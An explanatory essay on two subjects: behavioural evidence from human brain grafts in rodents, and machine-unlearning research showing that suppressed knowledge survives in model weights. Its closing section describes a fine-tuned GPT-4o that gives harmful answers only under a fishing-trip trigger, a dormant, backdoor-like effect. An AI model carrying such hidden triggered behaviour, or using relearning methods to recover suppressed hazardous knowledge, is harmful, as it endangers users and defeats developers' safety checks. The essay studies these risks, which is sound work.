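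On the first day, mice with grafts made fewer mistakes than mice without them. By the second day this advantage had gone.

Faster learning would produce this pattern if the maze was so easy that every mouse had mastered it by the second day. Chance could also produce it, because comparing two groups on several days gives several opportunities for a fluke. Calmer or more exploratory mice might also do better at the start without learning any faster. Moving the tunnel to a different hole would help to separate these explanations, since mice that learned faster should do better again at first, while a fluke should not recur. Commenting on the early findings before the paper came out, the geneticist Alysson Muotri told The Transmitter that the group had not shown "that the animal has changed its behavior". Better performance on a single day in the maze is only weak evidence that it had.

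Dong, Xu and colleagues (2020), a group in Nanjing, found a larger effect, reported in *Human cerebral organoids establish subcortical projections in the mouse brain after transplantation*. They injected three to five organoids, each about a fifth of a millimetre across, into both sides of the medial prefrontal cortex in young adult mice. This region is involved in emotion, memory and goal-directed behaviour. The comparison mice also had surgery, but were injected with cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid that surrounds the brain.

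Six weeks later, twelve mice with grafts and eleven without spent six minutes in an open field. The two groups covered similar distances, spent similar amounts of time in the middle and crossed it about equally often. At eight weeks, thirteen mice with grafts and nine without heard six tones, each ending in a foot shock. The mice with grafts froze more at the tone than those without. A separate experiment with organoids from another line of stem cells gave the same result.

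The mice had moved about normally two weeks earlier, so sluggishness alone probably doesn't explain their freezing. Dong and colleagues suggest that the graft may have helped them acquire the fear memory. But an animal can freeze more because it is more frightened or because it is worse at restraining its fear. The medial prefrontal cortex helps to regulate fear, and a growing graft might disturb that region. An injection of fluid controls for damage from the needle, but not for any damage from the graft.

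Dong and colleagues also broke the organoids up into about 50,000 separate cells before injecting them. Mice that received these cells showed no more fear than the comparison mice, and fewer of the cells survived. Human cells may produce the effect only if enough of them live and make connections, but a smaller surviving mass would also do less damage, so the result fits either explanation.

It is also uncertain how much of the wiring from graft to host was working at eight weeks, when the mice took the fear test. Fibres from the grafts had reached the hypothalamus, more than 4.5 millimetres away, within a month of the operation. But the clearest recordings of signals passing from graft to host came from mice at about five months or later, when stimulating the graft's fibres produced a response in three of the ten mouse neurons the group examined.

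Shen and Kokaia suggest that these mice became more fearful and the Stanford rats did not because the grafts were in different places. This is plausible, because the prefrontal cortex is closely involved in fear and the touch cortex is not. But the experiments also differed in species, age at surgery, comparison group and type of fear conditioning. Only the rats had to link a tone to a shock that came after a gap. Finding out whether the graft site was responsible would require an experiment that varied only the site.

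### A gain in learning

None of these experiments compared human grafts with grafts of rodent tissue, so they cannot show whether the human origin of the cells made any difference. Han and colleagues (2013) made this comparison in *Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells...*, which also reports the clearest case of human cells making a rodent better at something.

Han and colleagues transplanted human glial progenitors into newborn mice with weakened immune systems. These cells develop into glia, the brain's cells other than neurons. The most important glia here are astrocytes, star-shaped cells that support neurons and influence the synapses between them. Human astrocytes are larger and more complex than those of mice. By the time the mice were adults, the human cells had spread widely through the front part of the brain, and many had become astrocytes with the size and shape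 typical of human ones.

These mice learned a Barnes maze better than the comparison mice and remembered better where an object had been. They also learned a stronger fear of a place and of a tone. Mice that received glial progenitors from other mice showed no such improvement, so neither the operation nor the extra cells can explain it.

Measurements inside the brain were consistent with these results. Human astrocytes passed calcium signals to one another about three times as fast as the mouse's own astrocytes did. Mice with human cells also showed greater long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after intense use. Many neuroscientists think this process underlies learning.

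More freezing alone might have meant only more fear, as it might in Dong's mice, but fear does not explain better memory for an object's position. Because several tests agree, the finding is much stronger than one based on a single day's advantage in one maze.

The improvement in Han's mice also shows that common rodent tests can detect an improvement if it is large enough and affects learning in general. The Stanford group's failure to find one is therefore evidence against a similarly broad improvement, but it is little evidence against a change confined to touch. The two kinds of graft also work differently. An organoid is a separate piece of tissue that has to connect with the host. Glial cells spread among the mouse's own neurons and can change how well existing circuits work, so they may improve learning without any human neurons taking part.

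### Mice with a mostly human cortex

The Stanford rats kept nearly all of their own cortex, but in September 2026 the same laboratory announced mice with hardly any cortex of their own. Kaganovsky and colleagues, who ran the study, call them xenocortical mice, from the Greek word for "foreign".

Human neurons mature slowly, so in an ordinary rodent brain the host's neurons have made most of their connections by the time the human ones are ready. "They're always outcompeted," the laboratory's head, Sergiu Pașca, told Cottier in *Human brain organoid transplants mesh with mouse brains, forming active neural circuits*. To give the human tissue more room, the team deleted a gene that mouse embryos need to form the cortex and the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. The mice were born with about half the normal brain volume. A few days after birth, each received four organoids of around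 100,000 neurons, which grew to about four million neurons over the following months.

*Xenocortical mice*, by Nita Farahany and Anil Seth (2026), gives the fullest independent account of the results. Farahany is a professor of law and philosophy, Seth is a neuroscientist, and one of them sat on the project's external advisory board. They report that the hosts lacked about 98 per cent of their cortex and hippocampus. Three months after the transplant, the grafts made up 91.9 per cent of all cortical tissue in seven animals the team measured.

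That second figure is a share of whatever cortical tissue was there, and very little of the mouse's own remained, so it does not mean that the mice had a human cortex of nearly normal size. If a host kept exactly 2 per cent of a normal cortex by volume, a graft about 23 per cent as large as a normal cortex would reach the same share.

The team compared these animals with ordinary mice and with ungrafted hosts, which they call apallial mice. The table shows the results as Farahany and Seth describe them.

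| Test | Compared with ordinary mice | Compared with hosts that had no graft |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in a Y maze | Both did better than chance | Mice with grafts did better than chance; hosts without grafts did not |
| Time in the centre of a dark chamber | Less | Less |
| Standing up on the hind legs | Less | Not less |
| Trace conditioning (learning to link two events separated by a gap) | Worse | The same deficit in both |
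| Walking after a period of low oxygen | Impaired; ordinary mice were not | Impaired; hosts without grafts were not |

Whether the graft "changed" a mouse depends on which column one reads. Next to ordinary mice, the grafted mice look roughly normal in the Y maze. Next to the hosts without grafts, they seem to have gained a memory that they would otherwise lack. Both statements can be true, because one concerns how well human tissue replaces a mouse's cortex and the other concerns what the tissue adds to a mouse that has almost none. (Doing better than chance does not show that the grafted mice did as well as ordinary ones. Nor does it prove by itself that they beat the hosts without grafts, for which the team would need to compare the two groups' scores directly.)

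The trace conditioning result shows how a single comparison can mislead. If the team had compared the grafted mice only with ordinary mice, the human tissue might have seemed to cause the deficit. But hosts without grafts had it too, so Farahany and Seth point out that it may reflect the missing mouse cortex. The same reasoning applies to standing on the hind legs. Neither result suggests that the graft made things worse, but the graft apparently did not restore what was missing.

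However, the grafted mice spent less time in the centre than either of the other groups. A missing cortex cannot explain this, since the hosts without grafts were missing theirs too. Farahany and Seth think this possible sign of anxiety deserves closer attention, but it does not show that anything about the behaviour is distinctively human. A graft of immature mouse cortex might have had the same effect, and only a comparison like that of Han and colleagues could rule this out.

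*Human Cerebral Organoid Implantation Alleviated the Neurological Deficits of Traumatic Brain Injury* describes mice that learned to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. From the fifth day of the hidden-platform test, injured mice with grafts reached it sooner and by a shorter route than injured mice without them. Because both groups were injured, the result is evidence of recovery, but it gives no reason to think that a graft would make a healthy mouse a better navigator.

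Farahany and Seth conclude that nothing so far suggests new, non-rodent functions in the xenocortical mice. This is a fair summary of the tests they describe, but none of those tests measured social behaviour. That gap matters because the grafts contained cells resembling von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells that rodents do not have. These neurons occur in humans, great apes, elephants and some other animals, and biologists have linked them to social and emotional abilities. A mouse with such cells has not necessarily gained any of these abilities, but researchers have a reason to test for them.

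### From connections to behaviour

When neuroscientists call a graft integrated, they may mean that fibres have grown between it and the host, that signals pass along those fibres, or that the animal's behaviour depends on the signals. Researchers can see the fibres in a dead brain under a microscope. To show that signals pass, they have to stimulate one tissue and record from the other. To show that behaviour depends on the signals, they have to change the graft's activity and watch what the animal does.

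Experts disagree about how much of this the xenocortical experiment established. Farahany and Seth write that the grafts "integrated tightly" with the host's nervous system. But in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer, a specialist in brain organoids at the Technical University of Munich, says integration was well documented "at the cellular and anatomical levels, but not functionally". He says connections between the two tissues are necessary for functional integration but do not prove it. He accepts that the 2022 rat study demonstrated functional integration.

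Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research was less enthusiastic about the project. He called the animals "a highly artificial construct" and agreed only that the human cells are active and integrate to some extent. In his view, nobody can yet tell whether the tissue reproduces properties of a human brain or resembles one only superficially.

Some of the disagreement is about which evidence counts. Brain imaging showed coordinated activity across the whole human graft, and Pașca told Cottier that the cells were therefore "communicating with each other". That is communication within the graft, and Cottier reports that it remains unclear how much the human neurons interacted with the mouse's own. Muotri, who admired the technique, told Cottier that it is hard to separate the activity of the two kinds of neuron.

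The Y maze does not settle Schäfer's doubt. If hosts with grafts remember where they have been and hosts without them do not, the graft must do something, but it could help without processing any information about the maze. Neurons in the thalamus normally send fibres to the cortex, and many of them die if the cortex is missing. A graft could keep them alive by giving their fibres a target and supplying chemicals that neurons need to survive. The mouse's surviving tissue might then be enough to solve the maze. The injured mice with organoids may have benefited in a similar way, and the paper's heading for their results includes the phrase "neuroprotective effects".

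The immaturity of the grafts makes this explanation more plausible. Waves of activity crossed the xenocortical grafts in about a tenth of a second, a pattern that Farahany and Seth liken to human cortex in the middle of pregnancy. The grafts in the Stanford rats also fired in bursts, each lasting about half a second and separated by two seconds of silence. A typical burst involved nearly three-quarters of the recorded neurons. The tissue had no clear layers and few of the inhibitory neurons that control activity in a mature cortex. Tissue in this state seems unlikely to be able to track which arm of a maze a mouse has just visited, though it might still send crude signals that help other parts of the brain work.

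The grafts' immaturity also limits what we can conclude from the negative results. Genetic measurements of the rats' grafts at seven to eight months matched human tissue from late in pregnancy. The xenocortical study stopped 177 days after the organoids began to develop, which Farahany and Seth equate very roughly with the end of the second trimester. A graft that doesn't affect behaviour at that stage might affect it later. Rats and mice live only two or three years, so a human graft may never mature fully in one, but experimenters could repeat the tests on older animals.

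The other possibility is compensation, in which the host's own tissue makes up for whatever the graft does or fails to do. Sometimes the animal can already do the task without the affected region. In other cases, the brain reorganises and healthy tissue takes over the region's function, which is more likely in a newborn. Either could have hidden an effect in the Stanford rats. Their grafts grew ninefold in a region that handles touch, and may have displaced or disturbed some of the rats' own tissue. If other areas made up for this, the rats would have scored normally despite a real loss. Compensation could also hide a benefit if the rest of the brain was already doing the task well enough.

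Xenocortical hosts with no graft, which lacked most of their cortex, still explored their surroundings, and their walking did not deteriorate even after a period of low oxygen. Normal walking in a grafted mouse is therefore almost no evidence that the graft contributes to walking. The team removed one large source of compensation along with the cortex, so success in the Y maze is stronger evidence of a graft's contribution in these mice than in the Stanford rats. But the brainstem, the thalamus and other deep structures remained and could still compensate.

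Low oxygen damaged the human tissue, and only the mice with grafts then walked abnormally. This is puzzling because mice can walk without a graft. One explanation is that the nervous system had developed around the human tissue and come to rely on it for movement, so losing it was worse than never having had it. Alternatively, the damaged tissue may have sent abnormal signals to circuits that would otherwise have worked normally, which could happen even if the healthy graft contributed nothing to movement.

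Silencing a healthy graft would help to decide between them. Experimenters could use light-sensitive proteins that stop neurons from firing to switch off the human tissue for a few minutes while a mouse walked or explored a Y maze. If the mouse's memory failed only while the light was on, the supply of survival chemicals could not be the whole explanation, because the neurons that depend on them would not die within a few minutes. A sudden loss of signals might also temporarily disrupt the rest of the brain, so the experimenters would need to keep the graft silent for several weeks and test the mouse again. If the mouse recovered, its own tissue could do the task, given time to adjust.

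## Knowledge that survives unlearning

Researchers can't remove a graft from a grown rat and see how the animal would have developed without it. But model developers can copy a model and retrain the copy, and if the model is small, they can also train another from scratch without the data in question. Unlearning researchers can therefore compare a model that has supposedly forgotten something with one that never learned it.

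### Suppression and removal

Suppose developers train a model on some material F and then apply an unlearning method. Call the result U. Let N be a never-trained model, with the same design and the same training except for F. Testers may retrain each model for up to b steps, in the same way, before asking it about F. Write s_b(U) and s_b(N) for the best scores the two models reach, under any of the conditions C that the testers allow. The gap between them is

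G(b) = s_b(U) − s_b(N).

The method has removed F, up to a limit B, if the gap is zero or less for every b from 0 to B, allowing for chance variation. It has only suppressed F if U does as badly as N on the usual questions without retraining, but the gap is clearly above zero for some b up to B or under some other condition in C.

Suppose both models score 25 per cent on four-option questions about a virus, the score expected from guessing. After 100 steps of the same retraining, U scores 80 per cent and N scores 30. This 50-point gap means the method suppressed the knowledge. With enough retraining the gap closes, so the definition needs the limit B.

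Suppression can be partial. If U had reached 40 instead of 80, most of the knowledge might have been removed. The gap can also be negative, because a model that refuses every question about viruses will do worse than a never-trained model, which might get some right from general knowledge of biology. A negative gap alone does not show removal, since a little retraining may undo the refusal and make the gap positive. Even a gap that stays at or below zero all the way to B does not establish exact unlearning, which requires the two models to be statistically the same.

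### Four ways to make a model forget

The most direct methods run training backwards on the unwanted text. One of them, gradient difference, adjusts the weights, θ, to minimise

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ).

Each term on the right is a cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Because the loss on the text to be forgotten is subtracted, training lowers the total by making predictions on that text worse, while the other term keeps predictions good elsewhere. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, applied the method to a small model that could do arithmetic. At one setting, ten steps lowered its accuracy at multiplication and division from 87 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and its accuracy at addition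 and subtraction by six percentage points.

That formula doesn't specify when training should stop. When Lee and colleagues used it to make another model forget Korean, the loss on Korean text rose from about 3.5 to more than 30. A model that gave the same probability to every item in its vocabulary of roughly 256,000 word pieces would have a loss of about 12.5, so this one had become confidently wrong. Maximising entropy, a gentler method, trains the model towards giving every word piece equal probability on the unwanted text. It brought the loss on Korean to 12.4.

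Representation misdirection changes the network's internal activity instead of training on its outputs. Training pushes the activity in certain layers in a random direction when the input is unwanted text, and keeps it close to what it was before when the input is other text. In the arithmetic model, this method did more damage than the others. Accuracy at addition and subtraction fell to 62 per cent, while the model still got about 7 per cent of multiplication and division problems right.

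Preference methods train a model to favour one response over another. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, paired each true answer with a reply such as "I don't know" and trained their models to prefer that reply. A variant, negative preference optimisation, trains the model away from the true answer without supplying a substitute.

All four methods target a model's outputs or internal activity on a chosen set of text. None of their formulas measures how much information remains in the weights. Developers hope that changing the outputs will also remove that information.

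### Copying a model that never learned Korean

These methods might leave knowledge behind only because they train models towards the wrong outputs. A model that had never seen Korean would not behave like one trained to be wrong about it, so training towards the outputs of the first model might remove the knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested this under ideal conditions.

The researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), half English and half Korean, and another model of the same design on one billion tokens of English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text.

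At every point in a text, a language model gives a probability to each possible next token. The copy therefore had to match a whole list of probabilities each time, which is much more demanding than giving the same final answers. Lee and colleagues measured the agreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x)).

P(x) is the probability that the English-only model gives to token x, Q(x) is the copy's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero if both models give every token the same probability, and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the English-only model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A copy that gives 0.5 to each has a divergence of 0.37, while a copy that gives 0.89 and 0.11 has a divergence of about 0.0005.

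During the copying, the average divergence fell towards zero. On this kind of text, the bilingual model now predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never read any. Lee and colleagues also trained a network that started with random weights to copy the same outputs, and its divergence fell towards zero as well.

In the relearning test, the group trained each of the three models on Korean text for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens. This was less than one per cent of the Korean used to train the bilingual model originally. A model can seem to resist relearning only because the training steps are too large or too small, so the group tried ten step sizes, measured performance every five steps and recorded the best result at each point.

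| Model | What it had learned before the copying | Outputs before relearning | Speed of relearning Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-only model | English (it did no copying) | The standard for the others | Slow |
| Fresh network | Nothing | Almost the same | Slow, close to the English-only model |
| Bilingual model | English and Korean | Almost the same | Much faster |

The curves for the fresh network and the English-only model are nearly identical, but the bilingual model recovers its Korean early in the test. The same pattern appears at every step size, not only the best one.

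An arithmetic version of the experiment makes it unlikely that the bilingual model relearned faster only because it had read twice as much text as the English-only model and so was better at learning in general. Two models each trained for 1,000 steps, one on all four operations and ordinary English, and the other with extra English in place of multiplication and division. After copying the other model's outputs, the model that had once known how to multiply relearned much faster, as the bilingual model had.

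These networks are tiny by current standards, and the group measured their agreement only on text similar to their training text. The experiment is still the clearest case of two models with almost the same behaviour but different capacities. Someone who saw only the two models' predictions on this text could hardly tell which one had ever learned Korean.

### Why the fresh network was different

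This can happen even in a network with only two weights, a and b, whose output for an input x is a × b × x. One copy of the network has a = 0 and b = 5, and another has a = 0 and b = 0.1. They behave identically because both output zero for every input.

If we now train both networks to output 1 when x is 1, with a squared-error loss of ½(1 − ab)² and a learning rate of 0.01, the first training step adds 0.01 × b to a and leaves b unchanged. In the network with the large b, a becomes 0.05 and the output rises to 0.25. In the other, a becomes 0.001 and the output rises to only 0.0001, a change 2,500 times smaller.

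Setting a to zero hid what was stored in b without erasing it. Something similar probably happens in the bilingual model, which has millions of weights instead of two. Training it to copy outputs changes its weights only until the outputs match, so whatever else the network learned from Korean text can remain.

A fresh network starts with no knowledge of Korean to remove, and it learns only by copying the English-only model's outputs, which contain none.

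Developers seldom have a never-trained model to copy, so Lee and colleagues copied unlearned models instead. They applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model, then trained a fresh network on its outputs, a process called distillation. The unlearned model still had the suppressed knowledge in its weights, but the fresh network relearned that knowledge far more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases about as slowly as a never-trained model. The method worked less well on the arithmetic model unlearned with representation misdirection, which had removed the knowledge less thoroughly to begin with.

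Training a fresh network is expensive, so the group also tried damaging the old one. They mixed the unlearned weights with random noise N,

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN,

and then trained the damaged network to copy the undamaged one. Here α sets how much of the old network to replace and β sets the strength of the noise. The more they replaced, the more slowly the model relearned and the more training it needed to get its other abilities back. At the strongest settings it resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. The benefit was less clear in a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with two billion weights, when the target was knowledge relevant to weapons. The method did slow relearning there, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by nearly 5 per cent, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off.

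### Forgotten pictures that came back

It is hard to identify exactly which training texts gave a language model the ability to read Korean or multiply. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues avoided this problem in *From Dormant to Deleted* by using image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. They could list the pictures to be forgotten, and their networks were small enough to retrain from scratch without those pictures.

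One training set had 50,000 small pictures in ten categories, including 5,000 of aeroplanes. The researchers chose 500 unusual aeroplanes for the network to forget. After unlearning, its accuracy on these was about 50 per cent, roughly the same as that of a network retrained from scratch without them, so by this measure unlearning had worked. Guessing would give only 10 per cent, but a network trained on thousands of other aeroplanes can recognise some unusual ones.

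Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned network on only the retained pictures. Yet with many of the unlearning methods, its accuracy on the forgotten aeroplane pictures rose to nearly 100 per cent. The network retrained from scratch stayed at about 50 per cent after the same fine-tuning.

The retained pictures cannot have taught the network to recognise the missing ones, because both networks would then have improved. The other 50 points probably came from the original training.

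Siddiqui and colleagues needed unusual pictures because the unlearned and retrained networks behaved alike when typical ones were used. A network can recognise an ordinary aeroplane without having seen that particular picture, so accuracy on the picture is little evidence of whether it was in the training set. A test can detect retained information only where a model that was never trained on that information makes mistakes.

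Siddiqui and colleagues also found that the further an unlearned network's weights were from the original weights, the better it resisted relearning. This fits the results of Lee and colleagues, whose successful methods replaced many or all of the old weights. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed unlearning methods that push the weights away from their starting point, and these did better than methods that work only on outputs or internal activity.

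### Does retraining teach the knowledge afresh?

Critics of relearning tests can argue that if testers retrain a model on the facts it is supposed to have forgotten, a high score afterwards may mean only that the model has learned them again. Similarly, a month of French lessons will teach some French to a student who has forgotten all of hers and to someone who never studied it.

Giving a never-trained model the same lessons answers this objection. That model will also learn whatever the lessons alone can teach, so only the difference between the two models is evidence of retained knowledge. The experiments with Korean and with aeroplanes used this kind of baseline.

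For a large language model, there is usually no version that was never trained on the forgotten material. Researchers can instead retrain the model on data that do not contain the answers, as Deeb and Roger did in 2024. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model was made to forget the business questions in a benchmark, and training it on other subjects such as chemistry brought the answers back.

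In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the Harry Potter books and related text, then applied unlearning. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model replied "Emily". After the group retrained it on excerpts from the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger", it answered "Hermione Granger".

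Retraining recovered the knowledge in more than 70 per cent of attempts when the unlearning had been light. The success rate fell after heavier unlearning, which may have removed some of the knowledge or only made it harder to recover this way. Longer retraining did not always help. In a similar test with facts about invented authors, the success rate dropped after 40 steps of retraining.

Researchers call this benign relearning, because the retraining data look harmless. Yoon and colleagues found in 2026 that the form of the sentences in those data affects relearning more than their subject does. Many had assumed that relearning works by association, so that retraining a model on text about Harry's other friends restores the unlearned information about Hermione.

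The researchers used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from the benchmark. The researchers took a model trained on all 200, made it forget ten, and tested whether it could still give those ten authors' full names. They tried two kinds of retraining data. One contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions asking for the full names of authors the model was never told to forget.

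The questions about other people's names worked better with all three unlearning methods. In one comparison, the questions about the forgotten authors brought back nothing even after many steps, while the questions about other authors restored forgotten names after only a few. This is striking because only the questions about the forgotten authors contained the forgotten names, such as one asking in which city Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.

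Unlearning may have mostly taught the model not to answer a certain form of question. Practice at answering such questions would then undo the effect for everyone, including the ten forgotten authors. This explains the results better than the idea that relearning is ordinary teaching, which would predict the opposite.

The result also makes relearning tests that find nothing harder to interpret. Anyone who had retrained the model only on facts about the ten authors might have concluded that it no longer retained their names. Yoon and colleagues propose rewording the text in many ways before making a model forget it, and this made benign relearning much less effective. But a method designed to pass one kind of relearning test may still fail another, so the improvement does not prove that the knowledge was removed.

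### Asking in another language

Testing a model in another language can reveal suppressed knowledge without retraining. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught a model about 200 invented people in eight languages, then had it unlearn some of them in the same languages. They also tested it in Afrikaans and Spanish, which they had not used in either step.

They took the facts that the model could no longer give in one language and measured the share it could still give in another. When they used negative preference optimisation to make the model forget one per cent of the people, this share averaged 15 per cent across the other seven languages they had used, and 10 per cent in Afrikaans and Spanish. When they made it forget three per cent, the figures were 37 and 12 per cent.

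Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since a model can guess somebody's hobby, but guessing is a less plausible explanation for 37 per cent. After the larger request, an average of 41 per cent of the facts no longer available in Bengali were still available in the other training languages, so a company that tested only in Bengali would have missed them. English was the safest language to test in, because only 17 per cent of the facts no longer available in English were still available in the others.

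Xiang and colleagues studied why this happens, using TOFU in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Forgetting carried over between languages very unevenly. After they taught a model the facts in English, it scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the authors to be forgotten. Unlearning in English cut that score by 90 points, but unlearning the same facts in German cut it by only 17.

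The opposite also happened with a model that had learned the facts in Turkish. It could hardly answer in English, scoring 11, but when the group made it forget the facts in English, its Turkish score fell by 55 points. The model apparently used some of the same internal mechanisms for questions in both languages, even though it could turn the result into an answer in only one.

Comparing the models' internal activity before and after unlearning supported this account. Activity changed little in the early and middle layers, and most of the change was in the late layers, where a model turns its internal representation of an answer into words of a particular language. Xiang and colleagues therefore suspected that unlearning keeps a model from putting an answer into words but leaves the stored fact in place.

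The researchers tested this by reversing the change. They made a copy of the model from before unlearning, had it forget different authors, and recorded the average shift in its internal activity. Then they subtracted that shift from the first unlearned model's activity while it answered questions. This recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba, and about 90 per cent in Gemma 2. Random changes of the same size recovered much less.

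These figures are upper limits, because the group chose the correction strength that worked best on the forgotten facts. But nobody retrained the unlearned model, and the correction came from different authors, so it could not have supplied the missing facts. The result is hard to explain unless those facts were still in the weights.

### Memory in people and mice

Psychologists measured memory by relearning long before anyone built a neural network. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then timed how long it took to learn the same lists again. He calculated what psychologists now call savings:

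savings = (original learning time − relearning time) ÷ original learning time.

If a list took 20 minutes to learn and 15 to relearn, the savings are 25 per cent. After a month, Ebbinghaus still saved about a fifth of the work. A person may therefore be unable to recite any of a list's syllables but still relearn it faster than someone who had never studied it.

The formula can overstate savings because people also get better at memorising lists in general. An unfamiliar list of the same length, learned on the same day as the old list is relearned, would control for this, much as a never-trained model does for an unlearned one. An unlearned model's savings are the percentage by which it needs fewer retraining steps than the never-trained model. If a never-trained model needs 10,000 steps and an unlearned one needs 100, the savings are 99 per cent.

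In mice, neuroscientists can also activate the cells that may store a memory. According to the review *United states of amnesia*, the zoologist Richard Semon suggested in 1904 that an experience leaves a lasting change, which he called an engram, in specific neurons. In *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia* (2015), Ryan, Roy and colleagues trained mice to fear a place by giving them electric shocks there. Neurons active during the training came to carry a light-sensitive protein. Immediately after the training, the researchers gave the mice anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins and prevents the usual strengthening of connections between neurons.

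The mice showed little sign of remembering the shocks when they were back in the same place. But when the experimenters shone light on the labelled neurons, the mice froze. In the terms used for models, the drug had suppressed the memory without removing it.

Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026), in *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, repeated the main finding and added a stronger treatment. After the shocks, nine mice received salt water, eight received anisomycin, and seven received anisomycin plus a drug that blocks protein production at a different step. Both drug treatments weakened the mice's natural memory of the place. The experimenters then put the mice in unfamiliar surroundings and switched on the light. Mice given salt water or anisomycin alone froze more than they did with the light off, but mice given both drugs showed no significant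 increase.

Kim and colleagues suggest that anisomycin alone prevents the new connections between engram cells from growing stronger, but that the two drugs together prevent the connections from forming at all. If so, anisomycin alone hides the memory and the two drugs together remove it, although mice given either treatment do not freeze much when they return to the place.

Another possible explanation is that the treatment disrupted the labelling, which requires neurons to make new protein. A review, *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, points out that the moderate dose in the 2015 experiment allowed the labelling to go ahead. A stronger treatment might have left fewer cells able to respond to the light, so that a mouse would not freeze even if it had kept the memory. A weak effect could also go undetected in a group of seven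 mice.

Researchers disagree about what blocked the memory in the 2015 mice, though both sides agree that it survived. Ryan and Tonegawa, who led the work, blamed the missing changes in the neurons, which they thought were necessary for retrieving a memory but not for storing it. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2016) dispute this in *Rehebbilitating Memory*. A related critique, *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?*, cites an experiment in which a second dose of the same kind of drug, given just before the test, brought the memory back. The second dose could hardly have helped the neurons make the missing changes, but it may have returned the animals to the state they were in soon after learning, which could have served as a reminder.

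### What should "unlearning" mean?

Developers use "unlearning" for goals ranging from deleting somebody's records to making a model refuse dangerous questions. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should use the term only when they can list the training data to be forgotten and aim for a model like one retrained without those data. They would give other goals whatever names fit, such as suppression, refusal or editing. Yoon and No also worked on the experiment with the invented authors' names.

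Some researchers argue that a request to forget a subject has no definite boundary. A model that must forget how to make bombs might have to forget only the instructions, or a good deal of chemistry as well. If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Somebody has to decide such cases as a matter of policy, and there is less to dispute when the request is to forget a list of documents.

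The choice of definition also affects which scores count as good. On many benchmarks, lower scores on the forgotten material are better. But a model retrained without a document may still answer some questions about it correctly, from other sources or by inference. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score for forgetting, even though it behaves very differently from the retrained one. TOFU's original procedure includes a comparison with a retrained model, but Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers used the benchmark without that comparison.

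Their definition specifies which model to compare an unlearned model with, but lets developers choose whether to measure the difference in weights or in behaviour. If they measure behaviour, the bilingual model that copied the English-only one would count as having unlearned Korean, at least on the text its makers used. It would fail on a suitable measure of weights, because a consistent difference in how fast two models relearn has to come from a difference in their weights. A measure that the bilingual model passes is too weak for most of the reasons people want data deleted.

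In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) start from the premise that people who ask a company to delete their data want nobody to be able to extract it by any method. After unlearning in English, one of the models in their study passed TOFU's test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed on the same facts in Hindi's own script. Lizzo and Heck want developers to state which extraction methods they have tried, including rewording, translation and relearning. They accept that no amount of testing can certify that information is unrecoverable.

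The dispute matters in practice because deleting a list of documents and suppressing a subject protect different people. Suppose a company must delete ten stolen documents about a virus, and its model was also trained on another 990 on the same subject. A model equivalent to one retrained without the ten would satisfy their owner, but it could still help someone make the virus dangerous. Suppressing all of the model's output about viruses might protect the public from ordinary users, but the stolen text would stay in the weights, and anyone who obtained them could recover it by retraining the model.

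## Fine-tuning effects that appear only under some condition

People who test an unlearned model know which facts to ask about, but fine-tuning can also add a behaviour that nobody thinks to look for. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The fine-tuned model gave no harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

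### What makes an effect dormant

An effect of fine-tuning is dormant if the fine-tuned model behaves like a comparison model on some set of tests but reliably differs from it when a further condition, called the trigger, is met. Ideally, the comparison model was never trained on the suspect data.

A dormant effect is different from a rare error. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer in one conversation in a thousand, whatever the subject. Model B gives harmful answers only in conversations about the sea, which make up 1% of the total, and it does so in 10% of them. Both models average one harmful answer per thousand conversations. But in a thousand conversations about the sea, A would give about one harmful answer and B about a hundred.

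Fine-tuning creates a dormant effect, whereas a suppressed capacity existed before the change that hid it. A dormant effect also differs from an untested behaviour, which fine-tuning may not have changed. For example, perhaps nobody has asked the fish model for a sonnet about tax law, but if the original GPT-4o would write much the same sonnet, fine-tuning on the recipes did not affect that behaviour.

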